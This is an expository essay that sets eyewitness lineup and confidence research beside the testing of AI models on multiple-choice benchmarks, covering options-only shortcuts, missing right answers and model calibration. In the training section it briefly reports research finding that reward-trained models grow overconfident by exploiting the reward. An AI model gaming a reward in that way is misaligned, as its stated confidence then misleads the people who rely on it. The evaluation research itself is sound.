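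| Photographs searched | Picked the innocent suspect | Picked a filler | Picked anyone | Picked anyone, divided by six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 40.4% | 6.7% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 42.8% | 7.1% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 62.5% | 10.4% |

Dividing by six slightly underestimates the true rate for the two smaller databases and gives only half the true rate for the largest. A bigger database is more likely to contain someone who looks very much like the culprit, and police often search databases far bigger than these. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, the search covered about 49 million photographs.

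The size of the increase is uncertain. The 20.2% comes from 21 picks across lineups for only six culprits, so one or two very close lookalikes could account for much of it. Two of those culprits also replaced two from the study's first phase.

Argueta and colleagues also concluded that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their wrong picks, but the evidence for this is weak. On a scale from 1 to 10, average confidence was 5.8 for the smallest database, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. Only the difference between the last two was statistically significant. The averages also include filler picks, which made up two-thirds of the picks for the largest database, so they don't show how sure witnesses were when they picked the lookalike.

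A mock-witness test could easily miss this danger. The software rated the innocent suspects from the largest database as much more similar to the culprit than the other innocent suspects were, but about equally similar to the fillers. A mock witness, who knows only a description of the culprit, may see nothing special about such a suspect. But a witness who remembers the culprit's face is more likely to pick that suspect, and fillers who merely fit the description offer little protection.

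### Replacing the right answer with a close one

A tester creates much the same problem for a model by searching a large collection for the wrong answer closest to the right one. Suppose a model judges each option independently, and accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers and 30% of very close ones. If the tester deletes the right answer from a four-option question, leaving three ordinary wrong answers, the model will accept at least one of them 14% of the time. If the tester instead replaces the right answer with a very close wrong one, the model will accept at least one option 40% of the time.

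No study appears to have compared deleting the right option with replacing it with a similar wrong one on the same questions. The nearest evidence comes from *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, where decision models chose "none of the above" less often on lists of a question's own wrong passages than on lists of random ones. But that experiment changed all the wrong options instead of just one. It also had no random lists for the legal task, so we can't tell how much similarity contributed to the models' much worse performance there.

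A good replacement should resemble the right answer without being partly right. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of how AI tutors handle difficult student behaviour, uses a formula to find such options among teaching strategies from other cases.

Score = similarity of the classroom context × (1 − similarity of the behaviour) × (1 − similarity to the closest right strategy)

Suppose another case has a context similarity of 0.9 and a behaviour similarity of 0.2. If its strategy has a similarity of 0.3 to the closest right one, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. If the strategy similarity is 0.9 instead, the score falls to 0.07. The formula favours strategies that suit the setting but address a different problem in a different way. A model then rewrites all four options, including the right one, in the same vocabulary, length and tone.

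A wrong option can also be attractive because it is well known. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes six versions of each question that differ only in how well known the wrong options are. In one version, "None of the above" is correct, and the list contains one very popular wrong option and two obscure ones. A tester could study similarity in the same way, by keeping the question fixed and comparing the results of deleting the right option with those of replacing it with wrong options at several levels of similarity.

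### Models that see only the options

AI testers have their own version of the mock-witness test, in which a model sees the options but not the question. If the options contain no clues to the answer, the model should do no better than chance. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this with four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the position where the right answer appeared most often. The models did best on HellaSwag, where people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones.

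Training a model to spot right answers makes the giveaways easier to measure. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the options alone, without the questions. It picked the right answer on 39% of MMLU questions, which have four options, and on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, which have up to ten. Dividing 1 by these rates gives a rough functional size of 2.6 for MMLU and 2.4 for MMLU-Pro. The extra options in MMLU-Pro, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, therefore seem to have made the right answer no harder to pick out.

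Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone may not help with a stronger model. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options in eight random orders, without the question, and dropped the items it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Rewriting the wrong options instead brought the options-only score down to 16.8%. A score that far below the 25% expected from guessing is also a giveaway, because it means the options show which one to avoid.

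A preference for one position can look like the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% on the remaining questions because it answered A 92% of the time, and A was right 29% of the time. To correct for this, Ovcharov puts the right answer in each of the four positions in turn and averages the results. A model that chooses by position alone then averages exactly 25%. GPT-5.6 averaged 50% on a sample of 400 questions, so it was using the content of the options.

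Someone who picks the right answer from the options alone may be using knowledge of the subject rather than cheating. One exam question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a distractor changes "minor" to "various", which isn't the wording of the law. Someone who knows the law could spot this without seeing the question. A mock witness has no such knowledge to use, because a face isn't right or wrong by itself.

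Models can also infer the missing question from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, report that GPT-5 correctly answered 56% of questions on a school science test from the options alone. They also examined the written reasoning of three other models. When those models tried to guess the missing question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they chose the right answer and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one.

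*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an item as having a shortcut only if models answer it from the options without inferring the question. This reduced the apparent share of items with shortcuts in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, from 83% to 6%.

For answer-absent items, the main worry is that a model will notice the right answer is missing because none of the remaining options is written like one. A tester could check this by hiding the question, showing the model the options with and without the right answer, and letting it decline to choose. If it declines more often when the right answer is missing, it can detect the absence from the options alone. The tester would then need to find out whether the model had inferred the question or was responding to how the options were written.

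### Checking that wrong options are wrong

A partly right distractor does more harm when the right answer is missing, because a good model can no longer choose that answer instead. Adding harder distractors can create this problem. In *BenchMarker*, AI judges found a wrong option that appeared to be right in 22% of the MMLU-Pro questions they checked, compared with 10% for MMLU. They also found implausible distractors in 17% of the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 7% for MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one distractor is "does not change". If a tester deletes "zero", a model that knows the answer should still choose "does not change".

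The AI judges agreed with people on only about 80% of labels for writing flaws, so these percentages are rough. Kim and Jung excluded about 6% of their MMLU-Pro mathematics questions because another option might be right. Mathematics may have fewer such questions, or one check may be stricter than the other.

A plausible distractor isn't necessarily wrong. *SciCustom* (2026), a system that generates science questions, had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 500 of them. The distractors scored 7.9 out of 10 for scientific plausibility. When given the options and a simplified question without the scientific background, the model answered only 22% correctly, close to guessing. These results suggest that the distractors aren't easy to eliminate, but an accidentally right option could also pass both checks.

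The Arctic test by Wilcox and colleagues has a more suitable rule, which accepts a distractor only if the source paper contradicts it. A claim that the paper doesn't mention might still be true. Because a model made these checks, a specialist should review at least a sample of the items.

Two tests of answer-absent items are hard to compare unless both report the following.

- Who wrote the right and wrong options. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models write distractors that resemble one another's but are generally unlike those that people write.
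- How the tester chose the distractors, including any measure of similarity and the size of the collection searched.
- Whether the tester deleted or replaced the right answer, and how many options remained.
- How the tester checked that every remaining option was wrong, and how many items failed.
- How well a strong model does with the question hidden, after allowing for its preferred positions, and how often it then declines each version of the item.

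Testers should repeat the options-only check as models improve, because a stronger model may guess the right answer from the options alone even when a weaker one could not.

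## When a witness's confidence indicates accuracy

Even after a fair lineup, police and courts must decide how far to trust a witness's pick. Psychologists long advised courts to give little weight to how sure the witness was. In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court cited their research when it advised trial judges to stop telling jurors they could consider a witness's certainty.

The advice was based on correlations, which run from 0, when confidence and accuracy are unrelated, to 1, when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that the first studies, in the 1970s, mostly found correlations between 0 and 0.20. Those studies combined witnesses who picked someone with witnesses who rejected the lineup. In 1995 Siegfried Sporer and colleagues separated the two groups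 in a review of 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 for witnesses who had picked someone and a weaker one for those who had rejected the lineup. Many later papers cited the review as evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Why a low correlation can hide reliable picks

Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996 that the correlation between witnesses' confidence and accuracy can be low even when their confidence matches their accuracy perfectly.

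| Stated confidence | Group A: witnesses | Group A: right | Group B: witnesses | Group B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 80 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

In both groups, 60 witnesses are right, and everyone who is completely sure is right. But the correlation between confidence and accuracy is 0.37 in group A and 0.82 in group B. It is lower in group A because most of those witnesses are 60% sure, so their confidence can't separate the right picks from the wrong ones. A juror needs to know how often witnesses as sure as the one testifying are right, while the correlation measures how well confidence sorts the whole group.

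### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve comes closer to answering that question. Researchers group the picks by stated confidence and plot the share that were right in each group. If witnesses are perfectly calibrated, that share matches their confidence at every level, so 60% of the picks made with 60% confidence are right. A point below the line of perfect calibration means that witnesses were overconfident at that confidence level.

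A calibration curve usually counts filler picks as errors, but police already know those are wrong. Many researchers therefore also plot a confidence–accuracy characteristic curve, which includes only suspect picks. At each level of confidence, the two measures are as follows:

- Calibration: correct picks ÷ all picks
- Suspect-pick accuracy: picks of guilty suspects ÷ picks of guilty and innocent suspects

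The table shows both for the laboratory experiment with 6,230 participants that Wixted and Mickes reanalysed. It uses the published counts for simultaneous lineups, half of which contained the culprit, and counts a sixth of the picks from lineups without the culprit as picks of an innocent suspect.

| Stated confidence | Number of picks | All picks that were right | Suspect picks that were right |
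|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60% | 801 | 33% | 80% |
| 70–80% | 382 | 57% | 92% |
| 90–100% | 483 | 86% | 98% |

The most confident witnesses look overconfident in the third column but not in the fourth. The fourth column is higher because it leaves out filler picks, which make up most of the mistakes, so it depends on how fair the lineup is as well as on memory. Witnesses picking at random from these lineups would be right about 8% of the time, but half of the suspects they picked would be guilty, so the 80% in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The third column is the better comparison for an AI model, because police can discount filler picks in advance and nobody can do that with a model's wrong picks.

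Signal detection theory predicts that both measures should rise with confidence. A face that matches the witness's memory very strongly is usually the culprit's, while a moderate match could easily be an innocent person's. In the ROC example from Gronlund and colleagues, if half of all suspects are guilty, 95% of high-confidence suspect picks are right, compared with 59% of low-confidence ones.

### Experiments and real robberies

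Neil Brewer and Gary Wells published calibration curves in 2006 from an experiment in which people watched a video of a crime and then tried to identify a thief and a waiter from lineups. The experiment varied the instructions, the similarity of the fillers and the base rate. When half the lineups contained the person they were looking for, 27% of picks made with 0–20% confidence were right, compared with 85% of those made with 90–100% confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.32 for the thief and 0.36 for the waiter.

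Wixted and Wells recalculated the results of many older experiments using only suspect picks. Across 15 studies that used a scale from 0 to 100, an average of 64% of suspect picks were right at the lowest confidence and 97% at the highest. The figure for the highest confidence was at least 94% in every study. They also obtained the original data from three of the experiments that Sporer and colleagues had reviewed, data that had helped persuade courts to disregard confidence. The average correlation in those three was 0.37, but 97% of the most confident suspect picks were right, which supports using confidence to judge accuracy.

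Most of these studies didn't report how often people picked each filler, so Wixted and Wells estimated how often they picked the innocent suspect by assuming that the lineups were fair. In any one study, the person who replaced the culprit might by chance have been the most tempting choice. These chance differences should roughly cancel out over many studies, so the average is more trustworthy than any single result.

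The Houston field study tested whether confidence also indicates accuracy in real witnesses. The officers who showed the lineups didn't know which person was the suspect, and the suspects were strangers to the witnesses. Witnesses who picked someone described the identification as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative". The table applies the earlier estimate, that guessing produces one suspect pick for every five filler picks, to each level of confidence.

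| Confidence | Suspect picked | Filler picked | Suspect picks that were guesses | Suspect picks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 71 | 17 | 3.4 | 97% |
| Strong tentative | 28 | 33 | 6.6 | 85% |
| Weak tentative | 15 | 54 | 10.8 | 53% |

Some guesses land on a guilty suspect, so the last column assumes that 65% landed on innocent ones, the estimated share of innocent suspects in Houston. The researchers' own signal detection model gave similar results, about 97% for the most confident picks and close to 50% for the least confident. Both methods assume that only memory drew confident witnesses to the suspect, and the lowest figure comes from just 15 picks.

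A smaller field study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, published in 2006, supports the same conclusion. When the suspect was a stranger, 26 witnesses picked someone quickly and with absolute certainty, and 25 of them picked the suspect. If they had been guessing, about four would have. However, nobody tested whether the lineups were fair.

### The conditions

Wixted and Wells limit their claim to lineups that meet five "pristine" conditions, all from the 1998 guidelines. The lineup has only one suspect, who doesn't stand out, and the officer doesn't know which person is the suspect. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there, and the witness states their confidence as soon as they pick someone.

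The lineup must also be the first time anyone has tested the witness's memory of the suspect. Each time the witness sees the suspect again, the face becomes more familiar, and the witness may mistake that familiarity for a memory of the crime. Wixted and Wells think a low-confidence pick is unreliable whether or not police met these conditions.

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warned that although confidence is informative when police meet all five conditions, this doesn't prove that it becomes useless when they miss one. Many experiments show the harm done by unfair lineups and by recording confidence late, but Wixted and Wells acknowledged that nobody had studied in detail how missing the other conditions affects high-confidence picks.

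### How feedback inflates confidence

In 1998 Wells and Amy Bradfield showed why police need to record a witness's confidence immediately. After hearing a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect," witnesses who had picked the wrong person said they had been much more confident when they made the pick. The remark had therefore changed their memory of their earlier doubt. Most witnesses denied that it had influenced their answer, but it affected them as much as it affected those who admitted it.

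A 2014 review of such experiments found that confirming remarks raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. A typical mistaken witness who heard such a remark was therefore more confident than roughly 84% of those who heard none. The effect is smaller for witnesses who picked the right person, so feedback also narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong picks. The effect is well enough established that researchers now use it to test other methods. *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* (2026), for example, describes using feedback to check a new statistical model of witnesses' confidence.

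Officers can also give feedback without meaning to. In a 2001 experiment, Garrioch and Brimacombe led some lineup administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was never there. Witnesses who picked that position were much more confident if the administrator expected them to pick it. All the administrators had a script and denied giving any feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is can't give this kind of signal.

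Jennifer Thompson's identification of Ronald Cotton shows how much a witness's confidence can change. Thompson studied a photo lineup for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy." She became increasingly sure after the police encouraged her, and she identified Cotton confidently at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked his photograph.

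### Innocent people who look like the culprit

Confidence indicates accuracy much less reliably when an innocent suspect resembles the culprit more than the fillers do. In a 2015 experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, every suspect pick made with the highest confidence was right when the lineup was fair, compared with 80% when it was biased. Colloff and colleagues gave their culprits a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. About 86% of the most confident suspect picks were right when the lineup was fair, but only about 66% when the suspect was the only person with the feature. Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason why the most confident picks in this experiment were less accurate than in most others, even when the lineup was fair.

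In another experiment, the innocent suspect's photo was a photo of the culprit with the hair, skin, nose and face shape slightly altered. Witnesses who picked the suspect with the highest confidence were right only about 70% of the time. A witness can genuinely feel that they recognize such a face, because it closely matches their memory. Having witnesses state their confidence right away to an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect wouldn't prevent this error.

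Wixted and Wells think such resemblance rarely arises by chance, but police can also find a suspect who looks like the culprit by searching for a similar face, as they do with facial recognition software. Michael McAlister became a suspect because he resembled a sketch that the victim had helped make. The victim identified him, and he spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by another man who looked strikingly like him. Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the sketch or surveillance image, so that an innocent suspect doesn't stand out.

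### When the witness barely saw the culprit

Wixted and Wells suggested that high-confidence picks might remain accurate even when the witness had a poor view. A witness with a weak memory should seldom feel that a face is a strong match, so poor conditions should make high confidence rarer but not less reliable. Several experiments supported this, including a 2013 study by Palmer and colleagues in which highly confident witnesses were about equally accurate whether they had seen the person for 5 seconds or 90.

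But this works only if witnesses become stricter about what counts as a strong match when their memory is poor. Suppose a witness feels highly confident about any face whose match is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average for innocent people. If d′ is 2, about 31% of guilty suspects and 0.6% of innocent ones pass that threshold, so 98% of the high-confidence picks are right when half the suspects are guilty. If d′ falls to 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, only 2.3% of guilty suspects pass, and accuracy falls to 79%. To keep it at 98%, the witness would have to raise the threshold to almost 8 standard deviations, which practically no face would reach. So if witnesses with memories that weak are ever highly confident, their high-confidence picks are probably wrong more often than those of witnesses with good memories.

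*Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments in which high-confidence picks were less than 95% accurate. Some involved long viewing distances, and others combined several poor conditions. In two of these experiments, d′ was only about 0.30 and 0.57 in the worst conditions. In the paper's own experiment, 842 children and 213 adults watched a theft through virtual reality headsets, with the culprits in view for 6 or 34 seconds. High confidence didn't guarantee high accuracy even with the longer view. However, everyone's memory was weak, and too few adults were highly confident for the researchers to plot a curve for them. The adults' results fit the prediction that high confidence becomes rare when memory is weak, but they can't show whether the few confident adults were reliable.

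Wixted and Mickes replied to this criticism in 2025 using the experiment with 6,230 participants, which simulated viewing distances from 10 to 210 feet. Far fewer witnesses were highly confident at the longer distances, but those few remained highly accurate. Wixted and Mickes accept that this may not hold in extreme conditions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how poor a view has to be before confidence stops indicating accuracy, and how often real witnesses have views that poor.

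Some witnesses are also less reliable than others who express the same confidence. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people who were bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Young children tend to be overconfident too. In an experiment that gave children a good view, 87% of high-confidence suspect picks by 4- to 6-year-olds were right, compared with 97% for those aged 10 to 17.

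### From averages to a single case

Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence to diagnose the accuracy*, accept that highly confident picks from fair lineups are usually right. But they object that police and jurors have to judge one particular pick, and often can't know whether that lineup was fair. Even departments taking part in research can run unfair lineups. In a part of the Houston study separate from the results above, people who had read only a description of the culprit picked the suspects more often than they would have from fair lineups.

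The average can also be wrong for the cases that reach a jury. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 high-confidence suspect picks, 2% of them mistaken. If all 200 innocent suspects go to trial but 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, only 294 guilty suspects are tried, and about 40% of defendants at trial are innocent. With different assumptions about prosecutions and pleas, they get an error rate at trial of only 4%, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

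Berkowitz and colleagues also dispute what wrongful convictions show about confidence. Wixted and Wells wrote that in most cases where DNA cleared a person whom a witness had misidentified, the witness had low confidence at the first identification. Garrett had examined trial records from 161 such cases. In 34, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In 64, a witness had first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15, a witness reported never seeing the culprit's face. At least one of these problems occurred in 91 cases (57%).

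The records don't show how confident the witnesses initially were in the other 70 cases. Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases, and feedback distorts witnesses' later accounts of how confident they were at first. The records therefore show that courts often overlooked clear warning signs, but not that confident first picks are rarely wrong.

The lineup may not be the first test of a witness's memory. A witness might already have seen the suspect's photograph in a newspaper or on Facebook. Berkowitz and colleagues examined 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses and found that 321 of the exonerated people had become suspects because of a witness's memory. In some cases, a victim had noticed the person in the street and called the police.

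Police practice has improved, but unevenly. In 2001, no American jurisdiction required or used lineup officers who didn't know which person was the suspect, but by 2017 eight states required them by law. In a response to Wixted and Wells that the Association for Psychological Science summarises, Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan found that police use some of the recommended procedures more consistently than others, and asked how courts should treat lineups that meet only some of the conditions. Addressing the same concern, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund replied that confidence and accuracy can still be strongly related in such lineups. That is a good reason to record confidence every time, but it doesn't justify applying the 97% figure to a lineup that fails any of the conditions.

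### Confidence in a rejection

Confidence is a weaker guide to accuracy when the witness rejects the lineup, as Sporer and colleagues found in their review and Brewer and Wells later found in their 2006 experiment. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* (2023) limits the relationship to witnesses who pick someone.

A strong match between one face and the witness's memory is good evidence that the face belongs to the culprit, but a weak match to every face has two common explanations: the culprit is absent, or the witness remembers him badly. A witness who saw almost nothing could be certain that nobody in the lineup looks familiar, even if the culprit is there.

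Rejecting a lineup also means judging six faces instead of one. The witness could base their confidence on how poorly even the best face matches. Suppose the culprit's face matches the witness's memory better than an innocent person's by 2 standard deviations on average (d′ = 2), and the witness rejects the lineup if no face is more than 1.4 standard deviations above the average for innocent people. If half of all lineups contain the culprit, rejections are right 69% of the time when the best match falls between 1.0 and 1.4, and 91% of the time when it is below 0.5. But a witness may judge how unfamiliar the lineup looks as a whole. Five of the six people are fillers whether or not the suspect is guilty, so most of that impression doesn't depend on whether the culprit is there.

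Confidence in a rejection still has some value. Wixted and Wells analysed the fair lineups from the 2015 experiment by Wetmore and colleagues and found that high-confidence rejections were stronger evidence of innocence than less confident ones. Filler picks were evidence of innocence too, because a witness is more likely to pick a filler when the culprit is missing. Police often lose this evidence. In a national survey, 37% of American police agencies said they don't write a report on a lineup if the witness fails to identify the suspect.

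## Whether an AI model's confidence indicates accuracy

An officer can only learn how sure a witness is by asking, but a tester can measure an AI model's confidence in three ways. These can give very different results for the same answer.

- **Option probability.** A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If the options are labelled A to D, the tester can read off the probabilities of those four letters.
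- **Stated confidence.** The tester asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, and the model replies in words or with a number.
- **Agreement.** The tester asks the same question many times in separate conversations, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and counts how often it gives the same answer.

Suppose the question is "What is 6 × 7?" and the list offers only 36, 48 and 54.

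| Measure | Possible result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | 90% for 48 | How strongly the model favours 48 over the other options |
| Stated confidence | "70% sure" | The model's estimate of the chance that 48 is right |
| Agreement | 48 in eight of ten runs | How consistently the model picks 48 |

Only stated confidence is directly about whether 48 is right. The other two could be high just because 48 is the closest option on the list.

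Option probabilities are also hard to get, because companies often don't reveal them for their leading models. And if a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final letter may mostly reflect the conclusion it has just written, even if the reasoning was uncertain.

### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of several sizes on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the options were labeled with letters, the largest model's option probabilities were close to perfectly calibrated. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

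However, the researchers pointed out that a model can achieve this just by comparing the options, which lineup researchers would call relative judgment. To test whether the model could also judge each option by itself, they replaced the last option in each list with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and the probabilities for the last option became much less calibrated. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples didn't help.

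The models did better when the question proposed a single answer and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions, but overconfident at the extremes. It had more trouble judging its own answers. Without solved examples, the probability it gave to "true" usually stayed near 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped, especially when the answers were short. Seeing alternatives can therefore improve a judgment about a single answer, much as the diagnostic-feature theory predicts for faces.

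Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before any answer was proposed. The largest model did this well for trivia questions, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86. When trained only on trivia, it was often badly calibrated on other kinds of task.

### What training does to confidence

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, often by rewarding responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way gave option probabilities that were far too extreme. A simple correction, raising the odds between any two options to the power 1/2.5, mostly fixed this on three tests.

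If a model gives one of two options a probability of 99%, the odds are 99 to 1. The correction reduces them to about 6.3 to 1, a probability of 86%. This can reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't change which option the model rates as more likely, so it can't make the model more accurate.

Training that makes a model's probabilities more extreme also makes its answers agree more often across repeated runs. A model with a 99% chance of picking an option on each run has about a 90% chance of picking it in all ten runs. If the chance on each run is 86%, the chance of picking it in all ten is only about 22%. A tester could mistake the extra agreement for better knowledge.

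Stated confidence may also become less reliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research by Xie and colleagues, who found that training on example answers tends to keep confidence calibrated, while training on rewards makes models overconfident because they learn to exploit the reward. Cacioli cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

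### Leading models in 2025 and 2026

The best recent models can state their confidence fairly accurately on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

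Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. Someone who guessed every answer and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

One human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and the volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by about half and Gemini's by just over a quarter. The volunteer's larger improvement may only reflect knowing when a search had found the answer,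 and one person can't represent people in general.

The same two models look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says testers ask for an answer and a confidence estimate, then measure the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. In August 2025 the gaps ranged from 34 to 89 percentage points. In Scale AI's February 2026 figures, reproduced in the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 45.9% of the time with a gap of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34.4% of the time with a gap of 46.

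These gaps are probably exaggerated, because Scale AI and its partner accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions that models get wrong with confidence. Some official answers may also be wrong, including about 30% of those to text-only chemistry and biology questions, according to an independent investigation cited in the wiki article. Even so, a model's good calibration on one set of questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on another.

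A model's confidence can be far too high and still help rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems suitable for analysis, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). It solved four of the 17 problems with estimates of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The area under the ROC curve was 0.71, though with only nine successes the margin of error is about ±0.2.

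The model chose the problems partly because its estimates were high, so the set would contain many overestimates even if the model's errors across all open problems were balanced. The model also made these estimates before attempting the problems, whereas a witness expresses confidence after choosing, when there is more information to base it on.

In other tasks, confidence doesn't even help rank answers by likely accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* covers six leading models that tried to identify an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy or was higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a high figure depended mostly on which model had answered.

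Company reports and public rankings often measure how readily a model answers, not whether its confidence indicates accuracy. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, as we would expect if its criterion for answering had shifted. The news article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving a wrong answer when they could decline. Neither result shows whether the models were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

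### Confidence when no option is right

Every question in ConfidenceBench has a right option, so a model can be well calibrated on it without being able to detect when the right option is missing. A useful measure of confidence should be much lower on questions with no right option, because any option the model picks is wrong.

In the video study by Wang and colleagues, models' confidence hardly fell when the right answer was replaced with "None of the above". The researchers compared the probabilities six models gave to the options before and after the change, and the two distributions largely overlapped. For two versions of Gemma 3, most probabilities were close to 100% both before and after. When models picked a wrong option, they usually gave it a high probability and gave "None of the above" a probability near zero.

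A useful difference could still be too small to see in these plots. A fall from 99.9% to 99% would be almost invisible, but it reduces the odds from 999:1 to 99:1. If such falls happened consistently, a tester could use them as a warning. The area under an ROC curve would show this pattern, because it depends only on how the probabilities rank.

The decision models in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* were also confident when every option was wrong. Each model's probabilities for the options must add up to 1. The table shows the average probability each model gave the option it picked when the list didn't include "none of the above".

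| Wrong options listed | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 78% | 74% | 79% |
| Question's own wrong tools | 80% | 77% | 78% |
| Random passages | 58% | 49% | 71% |
| Question's own wrong passages | 61% | 67% | 65% |
| Articles not violated in the case | 83% | 87% | 87% |

The figures for GPT-6 Luna Decisions again leave out the lists that it refused to answer.

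The legal cases show that ordinary calibration can be misleading. When a case had exactly one violated article, the models' confidence differed from their accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points on average. When no article was violated, so any pick was wrong, they were still 83% to 87% confident. The dataset contains 655 cases of the first kind and 153 of the second. If a model were equally likely to report 85% confidence in either kind of case, only about 69% of its picks at that confidence would be right.

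All three models always chose "none of the above" when it was listed with the random passages, so they evidently had some information that the passages were wrong. Their confidence did not reflect that information when they had to divide the probability among the passages alone.

### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

A model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know the answer or because the question has none. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) argues that detecting each cause requires a separate signal. Wagner tested five small open models on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions without lists of options. For each question, Wagner measured the model's confidence, based on the probabilities of the words in its answer, and an answerability score, which a simple classifier calculated from the model's internal activity before it answered.

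The table shows the averages for Gemma 2 2B, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Type of question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers moderately well from wrong answers and from answers to unanswerable questions. If confidence has a standard deviation of about one in each group, a confidence threshold that stops 85% of answers to unanswerable questions will also stop about 59% of right answers. The answerability score identifies unanswerable questions much better, but it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A threshold on either measure alone will therefore perform poorly either at stopping answers to unanswerable questions or at separating right answers from wrong ones.

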